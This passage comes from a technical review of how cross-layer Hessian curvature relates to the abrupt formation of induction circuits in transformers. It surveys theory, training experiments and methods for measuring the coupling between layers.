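In a transformer, the within-layer blocks also contain model curvature. An abrupt drop in the loss is therefore evidence of negative curvature, but it doesn't show whether that curvature is within layers or between them.

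### Wider networks with small initial weights

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) give a reason to take single weights seriously as a stand-in for matrices. When the initial weights are very small, a deep linear network starts near the origin, which is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still go down. They proved that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, the network's path away from this saddle approaches that of a network with one unit per hidden layer, up to a rotation of the hidden layers. The result holds almost surely for networks of up to three layers, and with probability at least one half for deeper ones. They conjecture that training then continues past further saddles, with the rank of the learned map increasing along the way.

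They also found that two-layer networks differ from deeper ones in the same way. The Hessian at the origin has negative eigenvalues in a two-layer network, but in a deeper network it is zero, as is every other derivative of order lower than the network's depth.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extended the analysis to fully connected networks with smooth activations. They gave the first $r$ layers weights of a small size $\varepsilon$ and the rest weights of ordinary size. The time until the network leaves the plateau depends on $r$ and hardly on the total depth:

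- With $r = 1$, it doesn't grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.
- With $r = 2$, it grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.
- With $r \ge 3$, it grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$.

In every case, the escape time is also inversely proportional to $\Gamma$, the strength of the linear correlation between inputs and targets. For each $r$ from 1 to 6, with one constant fitted at the smallest $\varepsilon$, the formula closely predicted the escape times at the other values of $\varepsilon$. The predictions also held for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

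The exponent in the paper's escape time is closely related to the cross-layer entry. The paper illustrates its result with a chain of single weights, in which the ordinary-sized weights multiply to a constant $\kappa$. Differentiating the chain's loss gives an initial cross-layer entry between two small weights of about $-\kappa\Gamma\varepsilon^{r-2}$. For $r \ge 3$, the chain's escape time is about $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)} / \big((r-2)\kappa\Gamma\big)$. This is $1/(r-2)$ divided by the size of the initial entry, so the plateau lasts longer when the initial coupling is weaker.

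Rawal and DeWeese warn that Hessian descriptions "can be blind" to this delay because the origin is a degenerate saddle. This is true of the Hessian at the origin, but training starts at small, non-zero weights. The cross-layer entries there are also small but non-zero, and in the chain they give the right time scale. The within-layer entries are much smaller, of order $\varepsilon^{2(r-1)}$.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to transformers. The theory doesn't include attention and requires a linear correlation between inputs and targets from the start. Standard initialisation also doesn't make whole layers nearly zero.

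After learning, the cross-layer blocks instead concentrate the curvature in one direction. In the example with $n$ weights, every entry of the Hessian is 1 when $s = 1$. The matrix then has one eigenvalue equal to $n$, in the direction where all weights rise together, and the rest are zero. Without the cross-layer entries, all $n$ eigenvalues would be 1. *Depth, Not Data* (Deng, Liao and colleagues, 2026) proves a matrix version of this for deep linear networks with squared loss, assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and that the initial weights already line up with the target's main directions. Late in training, the non-zero eigenvalues form two clusters, and in a network of depth $n$ those in the upper cluster are about $n$ times as large as those in the lower one. If all the singular values start equal, the ratio approaches exactly $n$. Simulations with depths from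 2 to 7 agreed with these results.

In that equal case, no single layer's block has an eigenvalue above the lower cluster, so the factor of $n$ comes entirely from the cross-layer blocks. An optimizer that divides the gradient by block-diagonal curvature would overshoot by the same factor, because each layer would correct the whole error on its own. The proof by Deng and colleagues requires the model-curvature term to be negligible, so it describes a network that has already learned its task, not one going through the transition.

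### The induction circuit with three parameters

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reduced a two-layer attention model to something almost as small as these examples. The model reads $N$ pairs, each an item followed by its label, then reads one of the items again and has to output its label. Items and labels are random vectors, so the model can't memorise the pairs.

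The model has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. To simplify the analysis, Muşat and colleagues merged each head's query and key matrices into one, removed the value and output matrices, and appended each layer's result to the residual stream instead of adding it. They assumed that the weights start at zero, that training uses the whole data distribution at every step, and that rotating the vectors doesn't change this distribution. Under these assumptions, they proved that the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace, however large the model. Each dimension corresponds to a pseudo-parameter, a number that multiplies a fixed pattern in one of the weight matrices.

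Only three of the 19 became large in training, and together they form an induction circuit:

- $\alpha$, in the first layer, makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$, in the second layer, makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item.
- $\gamma$, in the output layer, scales the label that the second layer has retrieved.

When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the loss curve looked very similar and fell slightly earlier. The other 16 were evidently not needed for the circuit to form.

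For vectors that are orthogonal and of unit length, and a final item that always repeats the last pair, they give the loss in closed form. It is equivalent to

$$L = (1 - \gamma p)^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 (1-p)^2}{2N-1}, \qquad p = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + 2N - 1}, \qquad z = \beta\, m(\alpha), \qquad m(\alpha) = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha} + 2N - 2} .$$

Here $p$ is the attention that the final item pays to the correct label, and $m$ is the attention that this label paid to its own item in the first layer. The two attention layers meet only in the product $\beta m$, which is K-composition in its simplest form. Differentiating the published gradients once more gives the cross-layer entry:

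$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \alpha\, \partial \beta} = m(1-m)\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} + z\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial z^2}\right).$$

At the very start, $\gamma = 0$. Nothing that the attention layers do reaches the output, so this entry is zero. Training first raises $\gamma$ towards 1, at which point the model outputs the average of everything in the context. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are still zero then, the entry is

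$$-\frac{N-1}{N^2(2N-1)},$$

which is −0.0019 for $N = 16$. The gradient for $\alpha$ is zero at this point, and so is its own second derivative. Up to second order, then, the cross-layer entries are the only sign that changing the first layer could help. The second derivative for $\beta$ is about $2N$ times smaller than the cross-layer entry.

At this point $\beta$ has a gradient of $-1/(2N^2)$, so the point isn't a true saddle. Even when the first layer attends evenly to everything, each label receives a small contribution from its item, which the second layer can begin to use. As $\beta$ rises, the cross-layer entry gives $\alpha$ a gradient as well.

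The gradients determine the rest of the path. Muşat and colleagues show that $\alpha$ grows at $\beta(1-m)$ times the rate of $\beta$. Integrating this gives $\alpha + (e^\alpha - 1)/(2N-2) = \beta^2/2$, regardless of how $\gamma$ changes. The table gives values along this path for $N = 16$, with $\gamma$ held at 1.

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Loss | Cross-layer entry | First-layer entry | Second-layer entry |
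|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.969 | −0.0019 | 0 | −0.0001 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 0.938 | −0.019 | −0.026 | −0.003 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 0.620 | −0.109 | 0.008 | −0.038 |
| 4.4 (loss falls fastest) | 3.76 | 0.456 | −0.059 | 0.106 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 4.45 | 0.193 | 0.049 | 0.150 | 0.106 |
| 6 | 6.23 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.021 |

Fixing $\gamma$ is a simplification, because its best value rises above 1 in the middle of the transition. With the best value at each point, the events occur in the same order, but the negative peak is larger, at about −0.17.

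The pattern resembles the three-weight example. The cross-layer entry grows tenfold while the loss falls by 3%. It peaks at about 60 times its starting size and changes sign soon after the loss falls most steeply. Unlike the three-weight entry, it then fades, because $m$ approaches 1 as the first layer's attention saturates, and the factor $m(1-m)$ approaches 0. We might expect this effect of sharp attention from the formulas for the softmax blocks.

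But the within-layer entries also become negative before the loss drops. At $\alpha = 2$, the first layer's own entry is larger in magnitude than the cross-layer entry. This negative curvature comes from the softmax and was absent in the simple products of weights. A block-diagonal approximation gives no information about the first layer at $\alpha = \beta = 0$, but recomputing it a little later would reveal clear signs of the coming transition. The coupling ratio isn't very useful in this model because it becomes arbitrarily large where the first-layer entry passes through zero.

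Of the available calculations, these come closest to testing the growth claim for an induction circuit, and they support it for the absolute size of one entry. But they cover only the circuit's direction within a much larger block. The heads also have no value matrices, so the circuit is a product of only three trained parts, compared with six in the standard circuit.

### Theories in which the layers learn in stages

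Muşat and colleagues also proved that the three parameters pass one half in a fixed order: $\gamma$, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The time for $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for the other two grow in proportion to $N^2$. If layers learn one after another, the coupling between them might matter less. While only layer 2 changes, $\delta_1$ is zero, and so is the interaction $\delta_1^\top H_{12}\, \delta_2$. Block-diagonal curvature would then lose nothing within a stage, if one recomputed the blocks from time to time.

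The coupling is still present in such a theory, but it shows up between stages. While only layer 2 trains, the gradient for layer 1 changes by exactly the cross-layer block accumulated along the way:

$$g_1^{\text{after}} - g_1^{\text{before}} = \int H_{12}\, d\theta_2 .$$

If layer 1 had no useful gradient before the stage and has one afterwards, the cross-layer block produced it.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues describe this kind of dependence in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). In their synthetic text, the same token always follows a given trigger token within a sequence. They trained a simplified two-layer transformer in which only three matrices matter for the circuit: the second layer's output matrix and the key matrix of each layer. To find out how learning one matrix depends on the others, they froze some of them for the first 300 steps. The key matrices learned nothing until the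 output matrix had learned to map a retrieved token to the right prediction. The second layer's key matrix was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's was with the second's frozen. They also proved, for a simplified setting, that one gradient step on the output matrix, then one on the second layer's key matrix, then one on the first layer's, is enough to produce the circuit.

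The order is the same as in the three-parameter model, from the output back towards the input. However, the first dependence, between the second layer's output and key matrices, lies inside a single layer, so a block that covers the whole layer contains it. Only the dependence between the two key matrices crosses layers. Bietti and colleagues observed that training both key matrices together seemed to help, and they suggest that the two may reinforce each other.

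Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved that a more elaborate model converges to a generalised induction circuit. In their data, each token can depend on several earlier ones. The model's first attention layer copies earlier tokens forward, a feed-forward network selects the informative ones, and a second attention layer attends to positions with a matching history. They train these components one at a time, starting with the feed-forward network, then the first attention layer, then the second.

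In this model, the first attention layer learns before the second, the reverse of the order in the other two models. The starting points probably explain this. Each first-layer head is already biased towards a different earlier token, and the retrieved tokens go straight to the output, so there is no output matrix to learn. The second layer has a single trainable number, $a$, which starts small but positive. If it started at zero, the first layer would have no gradient. In the proof, the lengths of the first two stages are inversely proportional to the initial value of $a$. How fast the first layer learns therefore depends on a second-layer weight, even though that weight stays fixed while the first layer learns.

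Chen and colleagues say they separated the stages mainly for "analytical convenience", and they report similar results when all the components train at once. They argue that the stages should arise naturally because the components learn at very different speeds: exponential for the feed-forward network, polynomial for the first attention layer and logarithmic for the second.

The block-diagonal approximation depends on how cleanly the stages separate, and in the three-parameter model they don't separate cleanly. The path equation gives $\alpha$ as already about one eighth when $\beta$ reaches one half. For $N = 16$, with $\gamma$ at 1, the loss has fallen by less than 1% when $\alpha$ passes one half. The loss falls steeply only later, while both layers are changing together, and the interaction between them can't be ignored then.

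### Transitions within a single layer

Some transitions happen with only one attention layer. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied the first half of the induction circuit on its own, using a single attention head whose task was to copy the previous token at each position. They calculated which attention pattern is most probable for a given amount of training data, rather than following one training run.

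With softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumps from even attention to copying at around 300 training examples, in a first-order (discontinuous) transition. Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, begins to attend evenly to the whole context with fewer examples, through a continuous transition, and then shifts gradually towards copying. Networks trained with Adam, a standard optimizer, showed the same two behaviours.

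These results show how the model changes with the amount of data, not with training time, so they don't directly explain the bump in a loss curve. But they show that a previous-token head can appear abruptly even when there is no later layer for it to compose with. This model's attention and output matrices still multiply each other, but both are in the same layer. If the induction circuit forms abruptly, part of the reason may therefore lie in its first layer alone.

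In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) describe a transition that appears in the Hessian's within-layer curvature. They study a two-layer fully connected network trained on targets that depend on only a few directions in a high-dimensional input. Gradient descent finds some of these directions within a few steps. For others, which they call hard, the average gradient contains no useful signal early on. After the first phase of training, the Hessian develops negative eigenvalues that are separate from the rest and whose eigenvectors partly line up with the hard directions, but only if the number of training examples per input dimension exceeds a threshold. For a single neuron with a GELU activation learning the square of a hidden coordinate, the predicted threshold is about 6.0, which matches their simulations well.

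Montanari and Wang train only the first-layer weights and keep the second-layer weights and all biases fixed. The Hessian they analyse is therefore a single within-layer block, and the transition couldn't appear anywhere else, so their result isn't direct evidence against the importance of cross-layer blocks. With a convex loss, the Gauss-Newton term has no negative eigenvalues, so those of the Hessian must come from the second derivative of the activation. The result proves that a transition can have a clear signature within one layer, but it doesn't show how the signature would divide between the blocks if both layers were trainable. The proof also covers only the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The link from these eigenvalues to what the network learns later rests on a heuristic argument supported by simulations.

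## Training experiments on how the induction circuit forms

Experiments on the training of induction circuits have not measured cross-layer blocks, but several have altered the circuit or tracked other properties of the loss as it formed. They help show whether the transition comes from parts of the model that depend on each other, and whether those parts are in different layers.

### Moving the previous-token step into one layer

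An induction head needs keys that depend on both a token and the token before it. In a standard transformer, an earlier layer has to supply the second part. Olsson and colleagues built it into the head instead, using what they call a smeared key. Each head $h$ gets one extra trainable number, $\alpha^h$, and its key at position $j$ becomes

$$\sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h ,$$

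where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The key at B now includes part of A's key, so a second A can match it directly. In the notation used earlier, the part of the score that produces the match is $(1 - \sigma(\alpha^h))\, e_A^\top W_{QK} e_A$, and all of its trained weights apart from the embeddings are in a single layer.

One-layer models normally show little in-context learning, but they acquired it with this change. Models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than their standard versions did. Olsson and colleagues had predicted that the transition would occur even in one-layer models, and they describe the results as consistent with that prediction.

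A one-layer model has no second attention layer, so the interactions between the head's matrices all lie in one within-layer block. In-context learning of this kind therefore requires the match, which the standard architecture spreads over two layers, but not coupling between attention layers. The earlier timing in deeper models suggests that building the first half of the circuit normally takes up part of the training time. But smearing removes the need to learn both the previous-token head and how to read that head's output, so the experiment doesn't show which of them causes the delay. Olsson and colleagues also consider the evidence weaker for large models, where other mechanisms may contribute to in-context learning.

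### Clamping parts of the circuit

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) separates the jobs within the induction circuit. (This Singh is not the one who derived Hessian formulas for deep linear networks.) The model reads an image of a handwritten character and its label, then a second character and its label, then one of the two characters again, and has to output that character's label. The labels are assigned at random in each sequence, so memorising them doesn't help.

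Early in training, a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer assigned equal probability to the two labels in its context, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of $\log 2$. After a plateau, the loss dropped abruptly to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

They then repeated the training with some activations clamped, meaning replaced with ideal values from the first step while the rest of the network learned as usual. They used only one second-layer head to keep the circuit simple. In the table, "matching" is what that head's queries and keys do, and "copying" is what its value and output matrices do. To clamp matching, for example, they set the head's attention to 1 on the correct label and 0 everywhere else.

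| Clamped parts | Parts left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar to the unclamped run |
| Whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
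| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
| Whole matching operation, including the first-layer step | Copying | Smoothly exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the transition comes from interactions among the first-layer step, matching and copying. The products of weights in the small models behave the same way, with one factor learning without a plateau once the others are in place.

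Only some of this interaction crosses layers. With an ideal first layer, the model still went through a transition, although everything left to learn was in the second layer. A Hessian block for the whole second layer therefore contains the interaction behind that transition. The evidence for cross-layer dependence comes from the runs with ideal copying, which had a plateau when the first layer still had to learn and almost none when the first layer was ideal too. The difference arises because the first layer and the matching step, which are linked by K-composition, have to develop together.

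Changes to the data also affect the parts of the circuit differently. Adding more character classes delayed the transition by slowing down matching, while adding more labels delayed it by slowing down copying, a part of the circuit that lies within one layer.

### From clamping to curvature

The clamping experiments are good evidence that the parts multiply, but they don't show how the Hessian changes in a normal run. Clamping moves one factor to its final value, which changes the curvature between the others. In the three-weight model $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, the cross-layer entry between $a$ and $b$ is $c(2abc - 1)$. When all three weights are 0.1, this entry is about −0.1, and then clamping $c$ at 1 changes it to about −0.98.

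A smooth curve also doesn't rule out multiplication between components. The value and output matrices multiply each other, yet copying had no plateau when it was learned on its own, probably because standard initialisation doesn't make the two matrices small enough to cause one.

Singh and colleagues also show why it is hard to find the source of a transition by tracking a quantity through normal training. To isolate progress in copying, they took checkpoints from an unclamped run, gave each one a perfect induction attention pattern, and measured the remaining loss. The loss fell abruptly, even though the model learns copying smoothly when matching is clamped throughout. In the normal run, copying was delayed until the other parts of the circuit developed. A within-layer Hessian block could jump at the transition for the same reason, so a jump there wouldn't show that the transition began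 in that layer.

Before settling on clamping activations, Singh and colleagues tried taking the first layer from a fully trained network. The second layer learned much faster when that network had started from the same random initialisation as the one being trained. The first layer can write information about the previous token in many different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which ones to read. The important directions in the cross-layer Hessian block therefore probably differ from run to run.

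In the full model, the coupling was also spread over many pairs of heads, with many-to-many connections between three first-layer heads that attended to the previous token and several second-layer induction heads. Removing the strongest induction head reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. The first layer may also affect the second through routes other than keys. Learning slowed severely when all the first-layer heads had to attend to the previous token, and Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help the second layer copy labels.

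### Two stages in a small language model

The circuit also forms in parts when a model trains on ordinary text. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained a two-layer, attention-only model with about 3 million parameters and tracked its local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss is around the current weights.

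For a minimum $w^*$, the definition starts from the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. A bowl that curves upwards in $d$ directions has $\lambda = d/2$. If some directions are flat, more of the nearby weights have low loss and $\lambda$ is smaller. In practice, Hoogland and colleagues estimate it by sampling weights around the current ones, with a preference for low loss:

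$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler concentrates on low-loss weights. Another setting, $\gamma$, pulls the sampler back towards the current weights.

They divided training into stages at the points where the coefficient's curve levelled off. The model first learned which tokens tend to follow each other, and then longer common phrases. Previous-token heads began to form in the third stage, roughly from step 6,500 to step 8,500 of 50,000. During this stage, the loss changed little and the coefficient fell. In the fourth stage, induction heads formed, in-context learning improved, and the coefficient rose. Runs with other random seeds gave similar stages.

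So the single bump in the loss curve contains two different developments. The team could not explain the falling coefficient when it published this result, but asked whether the basin (the region of low loss around the current weights) might broaden because attention heads were beginning to compose.

The small models suggest one way that could happen. In the trained model with $n$ weights, the cross-layer entries leave the loss curved in one direction instead of $n$, so the coefficient is $1/2$ instead of $n/2$. So composition can create flat directions. However, this result is for a circuit that already works, whereas the induction heads in the language model formed only in the next stage.

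The fall could also come from the estimator. Its theory assumes that the current weights are at a minimum. If the sampler finds nearby weights with lower loss, the average loss and the estimate both fall. A model that is about to improve may well have such weights nearby, especially if cross-layer curvature is negative, as it is at the start of the transition in the small models. Hoogland and colleagues report that their estimates were stable throughout training when the pull towards the current weights was strong enough, but stability alone doesn't rule out this effect. This explanation involves a downhill direction towards a circuit that doesn't exist yet, whereas the other involves flat directions in a working circuit.

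### Coefficients for single heads

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to individual heads of this model. The sampler changes one head's weights and keeps all other weights fixed. Heads with similar functions had similar curves over training, so the method is useful for telling heads apart. But it can't detect changes that work only when two heads change together, and within-layer Hessian blocks have the same limitation.

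A quadratic approximation makes the connection exact. If the gradient is negligible, the estimate for the full model becomes

$$\hat\lambda \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[H (H + cI)^{-1}\right], \qquad c = \frac{\gamma}{n\beta} .$$

This is roughly half the number of directions whose curvature is well above $c$. It depends on the whole Hessian $H$, including the cross-layer blocks. The estimate for one head has the same form, with that head's own block in place of $H$.

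One can therefore look for coupling by estimating the coefficient for a first-layer head, for a second-layer head, and for both together. In the quadratic approximation, if $c$ is large enough to outweigh any negative curvature, the two separate values add up to at least the joint value, with equality only if the block between the heads is zero. For the trained two-weight model with small $c$, each weight alone gives about 1/2, and so do both together. The gap of 1/2 between the sum and the joint value comes entirely from the cross-layer entry. The gap would be the same if that entry had the opposite sign, so the comparison can detect coupling but can't show whether joint changes help or hurt.

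The joint value can also exceed the sum. For the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2b^2$ at $a = b = 0$, changing either weight alone has no effect, so each has a coefficient of 0, but the joint coefficient is 1/2. The entire Hessian is zero at this point, so a result like this would reveal an interaction that neither the within-layer nor the cross-layer blocks contain.

Wang and colleagues compared joint and single-head coefficients for two induction heads in the same layer. On computer code, one head's coefficient peaked several thousand training steps before the other's, and the joint coefficient peaked when in-context learning stopped improving. The same comparison for a previous-token head and an induction head would test for coupling across layers.

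They also estimated the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its diagonal entries, which excludes the cross-layer blocks even for the full model. The trace showed the start of the second and fourth stages but not the start of the third, when the local learning coefficient began to fall. One would expect this if the fall came from coupling between layers. But the evidence is weak, because the trace also excludes coupling within a layer and everything beyond second derivatives, and the estimates for individual heads were noisy. An estimate of the Hessian's rank, which does depend on the cross-layer blocks, was inconclusive because it varied with the threshold for counting an eigenvalue as zero.

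For single heads, the trace did reflect changes in the other layer. The traces of the two previous-token heads stayed on a plateau until their composition scores with the induction heads peaked. The within-layer entries of the two-weight model similarly depend on the other layer.

Wang and colleagues found a second multi-layer circuit developing at the same time. It predicts multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that needn't be adjacent, such as an opening bracket and its closing bracket. K-composition between this circuit's first-layer and second-layer heads rose during the fourth stage, as the induction circuit developed. To test the connection, they replaced the first-layer heads' outputs with averages, but only in the input to a second-layer head that matches brackets. Around the predicted time, this replacement began to raise the loss on nested brackets. This supports Olsson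 and colleagues' suggestion that the transition may involve composition in general, not only the induction circuit.

### Influence between repeated tokens

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of sampling to study how training on one token affects the loss on another. It samples weights around a checkpoint and measures whether the losses on the two tokens rise and fall together.

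Researchers trained a model with 14 million parameters, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and tested it on sequences of random tokens whose second half repeats the first. No two sequences shared any tokens. During training, the influence between the second halves of different sequences rose sharply, peaked and then levelled off. The influence involving first halves showed no such change. The induction scores of the relevant heads began to rise just before the influence between second halves did.

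In the quadratic approximation, the covariance between the losses on tokens $i$ and $j$ is

$$g_i^\top (n\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1} g_j ,$$

where $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of the two losses. The inverse involves the whole Hessian, so cross-layer blocks affect the result. But the rise may be due mostly to the gradients. Once the model has an induction circuit, all repeated tokens depend on the same heads, and their gradients become similar whether or not the cross-layer blocks have grown.

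Lee and colleagues also tested whether it matters when induction tokens get extra weight in training. In a model with 3 million parameters, they multiplied the loss on these tokens by four during a single window of 500 steps. In the unmodified run, induction heads formed around step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming stably. From step 2,000 to 2,500, it had little effect on when the circuit formed. In later windows, including those starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, it made the circuit form sooner, with heads appearing as early as step 5,000.

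The benefit of the later windows fits a circuit whose parts multiply together, because the gradient towards one part is weak until the others have begun to develop. This doesn't explain the harm from the early windows. The runs all started from the same initial weights, so it isn't clear how general the exact timing is. The result can be consistent with the evidence for steady accumulation in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, since a circuit can build up over a long period and still be more sensitive to extra training at some points than at others.

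### Which head comes first in larger models

In the small language model, previous-token heads came first. Xu looked for both types in three published models with a billion active parameters, and the order there is unclear:

| Model | At least 3 induction heads | At least 30 previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | about 6 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 117 billion |
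| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion |

The two types may appear simultaneously in Pythia and OLMoE only because of the spacing of the checkpoints. Xu's previous checkpoint for Pythia was at 1.1 billion tokens, so either type could have formed first between that checkpoint and the one where both appear. OLMoE has no earlier checkpoint.

The two milestones seem to occur in the reverse order in OLMo, but they aren't comparable. The previous-token milestone requires thirty heads and the other requires three, with different thresholds for how selective a head has to be. An induction circuit can work with a single previous-token head, and OLMo may have had several long before it had thirty. The OLMo result therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the order in the small model.

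The weights of one Pythia head changed a lot before it became an induction head. Between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, the variety of its outputs, measured as an effective number of directions, rose from 2.6 to 27. At 1.1 billion tokens, its attention to the correct position was still only about 4 times a uniform baseline, compared with 172 times at 6.3 billion. The variety of outputs also rises in other kinds of specialised head.

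Xu's results also suggest that the circuit in larger models has more than two kinds of component. One early-layer head in OLMoE attends to previous copies of the current token and never shows the induction pattern. Removing it lowered accuracy on a synthetic induction task by 3.2 percentage points, from a baseline of only 4 to 5%. A search limited to previous-token and induction heads would miss this head's couplings to later layers.

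The order matters for the growth claim because it affects how much the first layer depends on the second. In the three-parameter model, changing the first layer is useless until the second layer uses the result, but in a language model, a previous-token head can be useful by itself. Wang and colleagues found that the heads that later became previous-token heads were helping to predict simple multigrams at step 8,500, just before the induction heads formed. The weights of these first-layer heads could therefore receive a useful gradient without an induction head. Cross-layer coupling may then matter less for starting the circuit than the small models suggest, and more for making an existing head part of it.

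## How to measure the coupling between two layers at a checkpoint

Finding out how strongly two layers depend on each other at each stage of training requires measuring the cross-layer block itself. The methods below do this without storing the full Hessian, which has about 9 trillion entries even for the 3-million-parameter language model.

### The size of a whole block

A Hessian-vector product returns $Hv$ for a chosen vector $v$. If $v$ is zero outside layer $j$, the part of the result that belongs to layer $i$ is $H_{ij}v_j$, and no other block contributes to it. This gives a simple procedure:

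1. Set each of layer $j$'s entries in $v$ to $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and all other entries to zero.
2. Compute $Hv$.
3. Keep the entries for layer $i$ and add up their squares.
4. Repeat with new random signs and average the results.

The average estimates the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the block's entries:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H_{ij}v_j\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[v_j^\top H_{ij}^\top H_{ij}\, v_j\right] = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(H_{ij}^\top H_{ij}\right) = \lVert H_{ij}\rVert_F^2 .$$

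The middle step holds because the signs are independent, so $\mathbb{E}[v_jv_j^\top]$ is the identity matrix. With $K$ random vectors, the standard error is at most $\sqrt{2/K}$ of the true value, or 20% for 50 vectors. The error is close to this limit when a few directions dominate the block, as one might expect for a circuit.

Wang and colleagues used almost the same procedure to estimate Hessian traces, with 50 random vectors and 100 data samples. They averaged $v^\top H v$, and the cross-layer terms cancel in that average because the signs in different layers are independent. Measuring a cross-layer block requires the same Hessian-vector products but uses a different part of the result.

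Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use a related design. They multiply the Hessian by a random vector $v$ that covers all layers, then by the same vector with everything outside layer $i$ set to zero, and compare the layer-$i$ entries of the two results. The difference is $\sum_{j\neq i} H_{ij}v_j$, which combines the contributions of all other layers and so can't show which pair of layers is responsible.

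For small models, automatic differentiation gives exact Hessian-vector products. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (Gai, Huang and Wu, 2026) used one backward pass to get the gradient and a second to differentiate the gradient's inner product with $v$. This required the plain implementation of attention, because the faster fused versions don't support the second pass.

### One chosen pair of directions

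The norm of $H_{ij}$ has no sign, and it mixes the circuit's directions with thousands of others. If we already have a change $\delta_i$ in layer $i$ and a change $\delta_j$ in layer $j$ that we care about, we can compute their interaction $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$ with a single Hessian-vector product. We multiply the Hessian by $\delta_j$, keep layer $i$'s entries, and take their inner product with $\delta_i$.

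The value should be negative while a circuit is still forming, meaning that the two changes help each other. Keeping the sign is important because the interaction in the small models changed from negative to positive during the transition.

Reversing $\delta_i$ also reverses the sign of the coupling, so the directions need a consistent definition, such as the change that training goes on to make in each layer.

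### Four losses instead of derivatives

The same interaction can be estimated from the loss alone. Write $L(\delta_i, \delta_j)$ for the loss after both changes and 0 for no change, and compute

$$L(\delta_i,\delta_j) - L(\delta_i,0) - L(0,\delta_j) + L(0,0).$$

In a Taylor expansion around the current weights, the constant and every term that involves only one layer cancel, as in the second-order expansion in the introduction. What remains is $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j$ plus terms of third order and higher. Making both changes ten times smaller makes the interaction 100 times smaller and the leading error 1,000 times smaller. One can also cancel the third-order error by using changes in both directions:

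$$\tfrac14\left[L(\delta_i,\delta_j) - L(\delta_i,-\delta_j) - L(-\delta_i,\delta_j) + L(-\delta_i,-\delta_j)\right].$$

In the two-weight model at $a = b = 0$, the cross-layer entry is $-1$. Raising each weight by 0.1 and dividing the four-loss difference by $0.1^2$ gives $-0.995$. Raising each weight by 1, which solves the task completely, gives $-0.5$. A large change measures the average of the cross-layer entry over the whole region between the old and new weights rather than its value at one point.

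*Mixed-Precision Quantization for Deep Vision Models with Integer Quadratic Programming* (Deng, Sharify and colleagues, 2023) uses the four-loss difference to choose how many bits to give each layer of a compressed network. Its derivation assumes that training has converged and the gradient is close to zero. Measuring the interaction between two layers doesn't require that assumption, because the gradient terms cancel in the four-loss difference, so the method also works in the middle of training.

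The loss-based estimates were checked against exact Hessian values for seven cases in a small image classifier. The largest value, 0.171, was estimated at 0.147. The other estimates were within about 6%, apart from one case where the value was too small to compare at the printed precision. But these were all single-layer values, which come from a simpler difference of two losses, so the check doesn't directly cover pairs of layers.

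Removing negative eigenvalues from the matrix of interactions, as Deng, Sharify and colleagues do, would be a mistake here. They treat these eigenvalues as errors from the small data sample because the matrix should have none at a minimum of the loss. During a transition, the negative curvature may be real, and it is what the experiment is meant to detect.

### Separating the two terms

For a chosen pair of directions, the Gauss-Newton part needs only the model's outputs. Change layer $i$ slightly along $\delta_i$ and record how the logits change, which gives $J_i\delta_i$. Do the same for layer $j$, then combine the two through the curvature of the loss:

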